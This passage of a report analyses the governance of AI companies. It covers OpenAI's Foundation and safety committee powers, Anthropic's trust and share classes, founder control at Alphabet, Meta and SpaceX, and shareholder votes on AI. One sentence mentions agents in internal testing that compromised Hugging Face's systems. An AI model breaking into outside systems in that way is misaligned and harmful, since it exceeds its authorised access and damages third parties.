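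The Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model, "up to and including halting the release", even when the model meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. The committee has used some of this authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. The text on halting mentions only releases, but the clause on the right of approval covers "model development and deployment", and development ought to include training. The difference matters because the agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still in internal testing, so a power over releases alone would not have stopped them. The committee's exact authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, which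 Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish.

The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions has a similar gap. Refusing to release a model that can design weapons is clearly a safety decision, but a contract with the Pentagon, a cut to the testing budget or a deadline for the next training run could be described as either a safety decision or a commercial one. If directors call it commercial, they can consider profit. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could settle much of this by disclosing the wording of its contract with the committee.

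### The same people on both boards

Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. For most of the first year, he was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second, Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing frontier models. He remains a senior adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation but will now stay out of all model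 evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI there.

Christiano was appointed about a month before the deadline. Delaware required that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano clearly qualifies as the second. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). A strict reader could take "current" to mean already on the board in October 2025, although Not For Private Gain treated any second director as enough.

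Critics of the arrangement say a board cannot supervise itself. If the PBC's directors approve a risky launch, the Foundation's directors could remove them, but most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards and would be removing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

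The agreement's remedies for divided loyalty are weak. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties, given partly by the PBC's own chief compliance officer. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. However, Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

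One advantage of overlap is that the Foundation's directors hear about the business as it happens, whereas a wholly separate board might have to rely on whatever the PBC chose to report. A better arrangement might keep a few shared members for information and give outsiders the majority. OpenAI currently has a majority of shared members and only two outsiders, though both outsiders sit on the committee where independence matters most.

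That committee also needs staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". Yet the PBC must give the Foundation staff and technical access free of charge, and if they disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the Foundation could probably have a team of safety analysts if its directors asked for one.

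OpenAI's best reply to its critics is its agreement with California, which gives the state contractual rights over how the company appoints its directors and decides on safety. None of OpenAI's main rivals has given a state government such rights. OpenAI cannot leave the agreement without California's written consent, whereas a company can amend its own charter and a founder can change his mind. If OpenAI tried to strip the Foundation of its right to appoint directors, California would have at least three weeks to go to court and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The patients in the earlier hospital example still could not sue, but a public official with a duty to the public could.

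This is a good defence against attempts to abolish the Foundation's control, but it does much less to make directors use it. A judge can easily tell whether OpenAI gave notice or appointed a second outside director. It would be much harder to prove that a director thought about profit when approving a release, particularly if the director said the release served humanity. Enforcement also takes effort and political will, and both attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties.

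Outsiders can check little of this. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments and could confirm compliance with only five, including the Foundation's control of the Class N shares and the committee's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it found no evidence to the contrary. It rated three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the Foundation's right to staff and resources, and the independence of the board's majority. The coalition is a critic of OpenAI, but it based most of its doubts on gaps in OpenAI's disclosures. The PBC's first annual report, due around the end of October 2026, was the obvious place for OpenAI to answer them.

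Fried objects for the opposite reason. He thinks the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors were, and could again badly hurt investors. He concedes that the present directors, whom he says Altman selected, are unlikely to do "anything crazy", but argues that a structure has to work for decades, including under successors who may be less friendly. Both criticisms can be right. Directors close to the chief executive may leave strong powers unused for years, and a later board may then use them suddenly, when staff or investors don't expect it. Using the committee's smaller powers more routinely would reduce both risks.

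### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by turning a nonprofit research lab into a business, and wanted to reverse the change. His claims included breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. The jury's role was advisory, according to DW, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the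 western states. His company xAI filed a separate appeal there against OpenAI in a case about trade secrets.

OpenAI won the case, but the jury did not rule on whether it had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), and no court has approved its change of form. The outcome also shows how little donors can do to protect a charity's mission. Musk objected to a change that took place over six years, and the deadline for his claims had passed before OpenAI completed the restructuring. In practice, that leaves enforcement mostly to the two attorneys general.

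### OpenAI's plans to list

OpenAI remains a private company, but in June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed to list its shares publicly. It had not decided when to list. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *‘We Expect It to Leak, So We’re Just Announcing It’*, it said that some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company.

In September Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November Brockman said he believed OpenAI would be ready in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). The private funding round under way that month would give OpenAI money to continue if the IPO were delayed again.

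A listing need not weaken the Foundation, since OpenAI could sell the public shares that carry no vote on directors. OpenAI would then probably count as a controlled company, a listed company in which one holder controls the election of directors. Stock exchanges exempt such companies from some rules on independent directors, but OpenAI has already promised California an independent majority and independent audit, pay and nominating committees. Listing would also make it easier for shareholders to enforce the PBC's balancing duty. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the minimum holding they need to do so would fall from about $28 billion to $2 million.

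Investors may not accept those terms. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should the structure prevent a reasonable valuation. OpenAI would then need California's consent, and the Foundation's directors would have to approve any new shares that diluted their power over the board.

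## Putting an independent trust in charge of the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders control the vote that fills the other three seats. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust has no financial stake in the company and does not appoint the whole board.

All seven of Anthropic's founders previously worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told all of them that it could not.

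### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Most trusts hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Delaware also recognises purpose trusts, whose trustees pursue an aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed Anthropic's trust as the company's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic strike much the same three-way balance that PBC law already requires of its directors. No published rule requires the trustees to put the mission first in safety decisions, as OpenAI's directors must.

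The trust changes who can remove the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued in 2023 that a public benefit corporation's directors have little incentive to weigh the public interest, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", with votes but almost no money at stake. It expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on extreme events. For example, the trust could give managers a reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before trying to beat a rival to market.

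Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce its terms against the trustees. The trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis of the company's charter on the site AI Lab Watch, warned that shareholders might use the right to subvert the trust. The worry may be excessive, since a right to enforce the trust's rules does not include a right to change them, and Delaware's statute on purpose trusts expressly allows this kind of enforcement. The bigger gap is that nobody who represents the public can sue trustees who do nothing, whereas two attorneys general can at least take OpenAI to court.

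### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny, head of RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that works on global poverty
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity

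Trustees serve one-year terms. They elect their successors but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They hold no equity and receive no salary, according to *the trust*, an anonymous blog post from 2026.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, so it is open to the objection that it picked its own overseers. But someone had to choose them, and most have since left. The blog post names only three trustees in 2026: Shah; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Anthropic directly chose only Shah. The original trustees, or trustees they had chosen, picked the other two after hearing the chief executive's views. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a way for them to keep re-evaluating each other. But a trustee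 who wants to confront the company can lose the seat within months if the others want to avoid a conflict.

A second objection is that the trustees have too little expertise in AI safety. Anthropic promised trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the first five, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the three trustees named in 2026 is an AI safety researcher. In the trust's defence, its main job is to choose directors, which requires judging people more than models, and it can ask Anthropic for resources to hire experts. But the trustees also have to judge whether those directors are doing well on safety, which they can't do without some understanding of the risks.

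The trustees have a good right to information under their agreement with Anthropic. They can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The company must also warn the trust before some major actions. The 2024 charter required five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the votes. That is very little time for part-time trustees to understand a deal of that size and respond. By comparison, OpenAI gives California 21 days' notice before a change of control.

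### How one seat became four

Anthropic planned to hand over control of its board gradually. The documents for its first big investment round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In 2023 the company turned the committee into a trust, issued it special Class T shares, and promised it a majority of the board within four years. The charter then set a faster schedule, giving the trust two of the five seats from July 2024 and three from November 2024.

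The trust used these rights slowly. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. According to the trust, the directors it had elected became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined. That was about 17 months after the trust gained the right to elect a majority.

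Anthropic defends the gradual handover on the grounds that a young company works best with few people in charge, and that it wanted time to correct an experimental design. This explains the schedule in the charter but not the delay beyond it. Trustees may have good reasons to take their time choosing a director, and they kept their right to fill the seats. But while the seats were empty, the trust had no board majority to use in a crisis.

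The trust had an empty seat again by October 2026. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the seven seats shortly before the listing:

| Who elected the director | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common stock | 2 | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Investors with voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
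| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan; one vacancy |

While the seat was vacant, the trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If those three had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Amodei would have decided. A company copying this design should either fill vacant seats automatically after a deadline or give the tie-breaking vote to a director its trust chose.

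### Five classes of shares

The listing replaced a mix of common and preferred stock with five classes of common stock. Only one of the five is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The table draws on International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

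| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
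| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Class N shares usually turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer of Amazon's shares could gain votes that Amazon does not have. Anthropic has said it will commit 5% of its shares to the public benefit fund. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

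The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many other shares Anthropic issues. With 10 billion Class A shares, it would count for about 10.04 billion votes, and if the company issued another 10 billion, it would count for about 20.08 billion. Issuing new shares therefore can't dilute its voting power the way it dilutes an ordinary founder's stake. If every public investor voted against the founders, they would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%.

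The founders' financial stake is much smaller. According to the prospectus, each of them holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options and other rights. At the offering price of $83, that is about $20 billion each, or $141 billion together, a little over 9% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. Even if all seven founders keep that pledge, each will still have about $4 billion at the offering price, so the trust has just as much reason to watch them for conflicts of interest.

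### How many people can change the board

Founder LLC decides by majority, with one vote for each founder. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F share. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote. Anthropic's arrangement depends less on one person than SpaceX's, where Musk can decide a vote alone.

Suppose that the trustees also decide by majority:

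- Three of five trustees could replace the four Class T directors. If the trust has only three members, two would be enough.
- Four of the seven founders could replace the other three directors.
- Seven people, or six with a three-member trust, could therefore replace the entire board.

Neither group can remove the other's directors by an ordinary vote. The trust has the stronger position because its four directors form a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model. But NDTV Profit notes that the trust cannot fire Dario Amodei itself. It would have to persuade its directors to do so or replace them with people who would, and all four would have to vote for his dismissal if the other three directors opposed it.

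Commentary on the prospectus describes one of the trust's four seats as less straightforward than the other three. It matters who else has a say over that seat, because if the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, it does not choose a majority.

Under Delaware law, a merger normally requires the approval of the board and then of the shareholders, so the trust's directors could block a sale of Anthropic in the board vote and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote. The prospectus warns that this structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Outside investors cannot block a sale in either vote. They used to elect one director, in a seat that Anthropic created in 2023 so that the board would hear their views, but the founders now control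 the vote for every seat that the trust does not fill.

Because the trust elects most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under the rules of Nasdaq, where it listed. It uses the resulting exemption from independence rules only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, where, KSL reports, it has placed Daniela Amodei. The board has an independent majority, and independent directors fill the audit and pay committees. Still, this use of the exemption is awkward, because a trust meant to check the managers gives Anthropic the legal status that allows one of them onto the committee that handles nominations.

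### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's lawyers had to consider what would happen if the trustees used their power badly. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the directors. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, a power Anthropic called a failsafe.

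Anthropic did not publish the size of the supermajority, but AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. The charter gave the voting thresholds for changing the Class T provisions, which shareholders could meet either class by class or with a larger share of all the votes. The thresholds rose in November 2025.

| Approval required by the old charter | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
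|---|---|---|
| Route 1: founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| Route 1: first-round (Series A) preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| Route 1: other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |
| Route 2: all votes except the trust's | 75% | 85% |
| Directors, on either route | 75% | 75% |

The rule in the last row gave the trust the most protection. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to vote to weaken it. The first route also required the founders' support, and investors could use the second route without that support only if the founders held no more than 15% of the votes.

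These rules covered amendments to the charter, however, and the trust has its own agreement. loops read the version of the charter in force in October 2026 and found no clause that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any mechanism for ending the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public and which the trust does not have to file.

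According to commentary on the prospectus, the founders and employees have together been able to overrule the trust since the listing. The employees' share of this power probably comes from their Class E votes. The power's practical effect depends on what percentage each group needs, whether the directors must also approve, and how much warning the trustees get. A vote of insiders alone could end a dispute in days, whereas requiring six of seven directors to agree would make the override a last resort.

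Moving the override from investors to insiders protects the trust from some investor pressure. Amazon and Google cannot use Class N shares to help remove it, and a hedge fund cannot do so by buying Class A shares. The trust is less protected from the founders. Anthropic's founders and staff could defeat it with a vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their directors in 2023. A vote does less damage than a mass resignation, but this power means the trust can restrain the company only when its founders and employees disagree with each other.

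The reply is that these employees have unusual incentives, because they earn their Class E votes by pledging shares to charity. The most influential of them have therefore given up the most money. They may also understand a model's dangers better than three trustees from outside the field. But their charities still gain when the share price rises, and people who work on a model every day may be too confident in it.

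### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' control has no fixed end date. If Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. Five of the seven founders would have to leave to trigger this, and the redemption would come about a year and a half after the fifth departure.

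Control could narrow to two people before that point. Only continuing founders vote in Founder LLC, so three founders can direct the Class F share when five remain, and two can when three remain. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei could by themselves direct 50.1% of the general votes if only one other founder stayed. A higher minimum, such as five remaining founders, would have kept the power spread more widely.

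Once the Class F share is gone, public shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups of similar size and hold an election for one group each year, for a three-year term. If each group contained one of the three ordinary seats, shareholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors. KSL notes that most large American companies have moved this century towards electing every director annually, because annual elections make boards more responsive to shareholders on matters such as pay and strategy.

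The trust will keep its majority through all this. It will be much stronger than today because the founders will no longer hold a majority of the general votes and the employees will have lost theirs. A buyer could acquire every Class A share and still face four directors chosen by the trustees. The staggered terms would matter most if the trust had also disappeared, because they would then be the main obstacle to a hostile takeover.

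### Guardians who do too much

Fried's comparison between OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's is part of a larger argument about whether investors should be able to remove a company's guardians. Critics usually say that guardians do too little to protect the mission, because they earn nothing by pursuing it and founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to give way. The paper summarised in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* accepts this, but adds that guardians may also do too much, because they don't answer to investors and lose no money when a decision goes wrong. At worst, they harm both the investors and the mission.

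Its main example is Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer-goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed that a board of independent directors, who chose their own successors, could override it to protect the ice-cream maker's social mission and brand. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered sales there inconsistent with the mission.

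The announcement led to counter-boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever. An activist investor intervened, the chief executive resigned, and Unilever lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The directors also lost, because they had helped to make permanent the sales they wanted to stop. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

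The paper finds the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023 and concludes that guardians "can be worse than useless". It considers Anthropic safer for investors because, before the listing, a supermajority of shareholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had elected. Trustees who know about this "kill switch" are likely to avoid extreme decisions, and investors can dismiss them if they don't. The paper expects any future company with guardians to copy the idea.

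The Ben & Jerry's case shows that a legal right to override an owner does not guarantee the result the guardians want. It is weaker evidence about how often guardians fail, because the paper counts only three companies with guardians of this kind, and two bad episodes among them cannot establish a rate. Disagreements at Ben & Jerry's also stayed private for some twenty years before the crisis, and the guardians may have done useful work in that time that was never reported. Investors were also angry about Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for a consumer-health business in January 2022, so Ben & Jerry's did not cause all of Unilever's troubles.

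The incentives also differed. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, so its directors could impose enormous costs on a parent company whose other products had nothing to do with their mission. Anthropic's trustees oversee the whole company, and they would lose their influence over AI if they ruined the company. Ben & Jerry's decision on Israel was also a public political stand that was bound to divide customers, unlike a delay for more safety tests.

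The record of older foundations suggests that guardians and outside investors can sometimes coexist. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has controlled most of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk for decades while owning only about a quarter of its shares, and the company has prospered. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, though, the foundation has a lot of money in the company it controls, which supports the paper's point about incentives.

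A kill switch also makes it more likely that the trust will do too little. Trustees who fear losing their position may give way before anyone calls a vote, and outsiders would see only a trust that never objected. So far the trust has shown more signs of doing too little than too much. It filled its seats late and has not publicly forced a decision on the company. The paper defends the switch as a way to protect investors' money, and that defence depends on investors holding the switch. If the founders and employees hold it instead, it protects the people the trust is supposed to oversee. To keep a failsafe without this weakness, a company could require the consent of several groups with different interests, including most of the directors, and a waiting period before the switch is used, during which the trustees can publish their side of the dispute.

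## Leaving control with founders and shareholders: Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon

Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon have no mission guardian. Only shareholders elect their directors, so whoever holds most of the votes has the final say over the AI labs inside them. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold most of the votes through supervoting shares. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder.

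| Company | Votes per share | Largest holders of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Class A: 1; Class B: 10; Class C: none | Larry Page, 27.4%, and Sergey Brin, 25.3% |
| Meta | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% |
| SpaceX | Class A: 1; Class B: 10 | Elon Musk, about 82% at listing |
| Microsoft | 1 | Fund managers, none with more than about a tenth |
| Amazon | 1 | Jeff Bezos and fund managers, none with more than about a tenth |

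### Alphabet and Meta

Insiders own nearly all of Alphabet's Class B shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, calculates that these make up 6.9% of all shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. The largest disclosed outside holder, the fund manager BlackRock, has 2.5%. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which have no votes, so it can issue more of them without diluting the founders' control. The founders lose votes if they sell, because a Class B share turns into an ordinary Class A share on sale or transfer, according to a prospectus supplement published by Stifel (2026).

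Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board, but Sundar Pichai runs the company as chief executive. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) counts seven of the ten directors as independent, including the chair, John Hennessy. The founders could replace any of them, but only together, since neither holds a majority of the votes alone.

Mark Zuckerberg can decide Meta's shareholder votes without anyone else's agreement. He owns almost all of the company's Class B stock, according to *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, a shareholder proposal published by PRI, an international network of investors. That gives him 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. He is also Meta's chief executive and chair, and the directors who supervise him depend on his votes for their seats.

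### SpaceX and the former xAI

Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, acquired the owner of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

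According to the prospectus, Musk would hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Later press reports still put his share at about 85%, which matches the 85.1% that investingLive (2026) took from the company's first filing in May.

Directors can normally dismiss a founder as chief executive even if he holds most of the votes, although he can then replace them. SpaceX's directors lack the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, which OpenAI's directors used against Sam Altman in 2023. Only a majority of the Class B votes, counted separately, can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, and in May he held 93.6% of the Class B shares. Overseers of investment funds wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can therefore be fired only if he votes against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that such a provision is "not common",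 because boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive.

Musk could also keep control after selling a large number of his shares. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that Class B holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. If Musk held the only one left, he could still choose most of the board by himself.

Musk can also vote shares he has not yet earned. In January 2026 the board granted him 1 billion Class B shares, which he will earn only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. In March it granted him another 302 million, which depend on market value and on data centres in space. Each share carries ten votes, so the two grants give him about 13 billion votes, more than 20 times the number carried by all the shares SpaceX offered to the public.

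SpaceX uses the exemption for controlled companies to put Antonio Gracias on its pay and nominating committee. Its prospectus describes only the other two members as independent. One of the directors SpaceX considered independent, the Alphabet executive Donald Harrison, resigned in November 2026. SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company (Arroyo, 2026, *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election*).

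Independent directors at SpaceX and Tesla are studying a merger. Tesla has one class of shares, and Musk holds about 20% of its votes. Analysts at Barclays estimate that if SpaceX bought Tesla, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company but hold 56% of its votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. His majority would be smaller than the one he has at SpaceX today, but it would give him control over Tesla's robots and cars as well as SpaceXAI's models.

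### Microsoft and Amazon

At Microsoft and Amazon, every share carries one vote. The largest shareholders are mostly fund managers such as Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which invest the savings of millions of people. Bezos, Amazon's founder and chair, is also one of its large shareholders but cannot win a vote alone. Each company's directors can dismiss its chief executive, and a coalition of investors could replace the directors.

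Such coalitions rarely form. Director elections at large companies usually have no rival candidates, so the board in effect proposes its own successors and shareholders approve them. Many of the funds track an index, so they cannot sell a company they think is badly run, and they gain little by studying it more closely than other funds do. Managers therefore have a lot of freedom as long as profits hold up.

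Index funds have one reason to care about AI risk that a founder lacks: they own shares in almost every large company, so if a Microsoft model caused a disaster, they would lose money on their other holdings. Under *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, an ordinary Delaware board has no duty to protect those other holdings, but the funds can consider them when voting. So far they have not used their votes to force any of these companies to slow down.

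### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, tried for years to secure a mission guardian inside Google, which bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, its founders negotiated a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it. Google never published the board's membership.

The founders then sought a separate legal structure. An early idea was to make DeepMind its own company within Alphabet, the parent that Google created in 2015. A later one was a "global interest company" with a public mission and partly independent directors. They also considered a company limited by guarantee, a British form that many charities use. Such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum if it closes, so Alphabet could have funded DeepMind without owning it. In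 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff about the plan to separate.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that DeepMind had told its staff the month before. According to the newspaper, the founders had argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. But they had already sold the company and depended on the buyer's money. In 2019, DeepMind lost about £477 million and Google wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. Founders who want a guardian have far more bargaining power before a sale, when the buyer still needs their agreement.

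In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind as a for-profit company that is part of Google. The lab's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products against Google's AI principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by another co-founder, Shane Legg, works on the risks of more powerful systems. Both councils consist of company employees, and Google can change their membership or powers without outside approval.

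In October 2025, Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee of independent directors to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* notes that the new committee met once that year, while the audit committee met 13 times.

### What shareholders' votes on AI show

Outside shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. They usually ask the board for a report or a change of policy, and the board may ignore such a proposal even if it passes.

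In 2024 Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, proposed that Alphabet and Meta report on misinformation from generative AI. The proposal won about 18% of the votes at Alphabet and 17% at Meta. Roughly a tenth of the votes at Amazon that year backed creating a board committee on AI. At Microsoft, about 36% backed a report on where the company gets its AI training data. The following year, 12.3% of the votes at Alphabet backed a proposal on oversight of AI data.

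These percentages are hard to compare because a founder with most of the votes can make a popular proposal appear to have little support. Removing the founder's votes corrects for this. If the founder casts a share *f* of the votes, all against, and total support is *s*, then support among the other shareholders is *s*/(1 − *f*). For example, if *f* is 0.61 and *s* is 0.20, support among the others is 0.20/0.39, or 51%. The proposal would have lost by four to one overall despite winning a slim majority of the other votes. It could not have passed even with all of those votes, which make up only 39% of the total.

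The AI data proposal at Meta's meeting in May 2026 is a real example. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives 503.7 million votes for and 4,446.9 million against, so support was 10.2%. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's analysis of the meeting, subtracts Zuckerberg's 3,418.9 million votes from those against:

- Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast was 3,418.9/4,950.7, so *f* = 0.69.
- Support among the others was 0.1017/(1 − 0.6906), or 32.9%.

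Here *f* is Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast. It is 0.69, higher than his 61% of all possible votes, because many other shareholders did not vote. Using 0.61 would have put the other shareholders' support at only 26%. Zuckerberg owns part of the company, so he would have a say under any voting rule. If each of his shares had carried one vote instead of ten, total support would have been about 27%.

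The table lists the AI proposals at the two companies in 2026. The estimates for Alphabet exclude all Class B votes, assuming that their holders all sided with the board.

| Proposal | Support as counted | Estimated support without the founder or Class B votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection review of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet: oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
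| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

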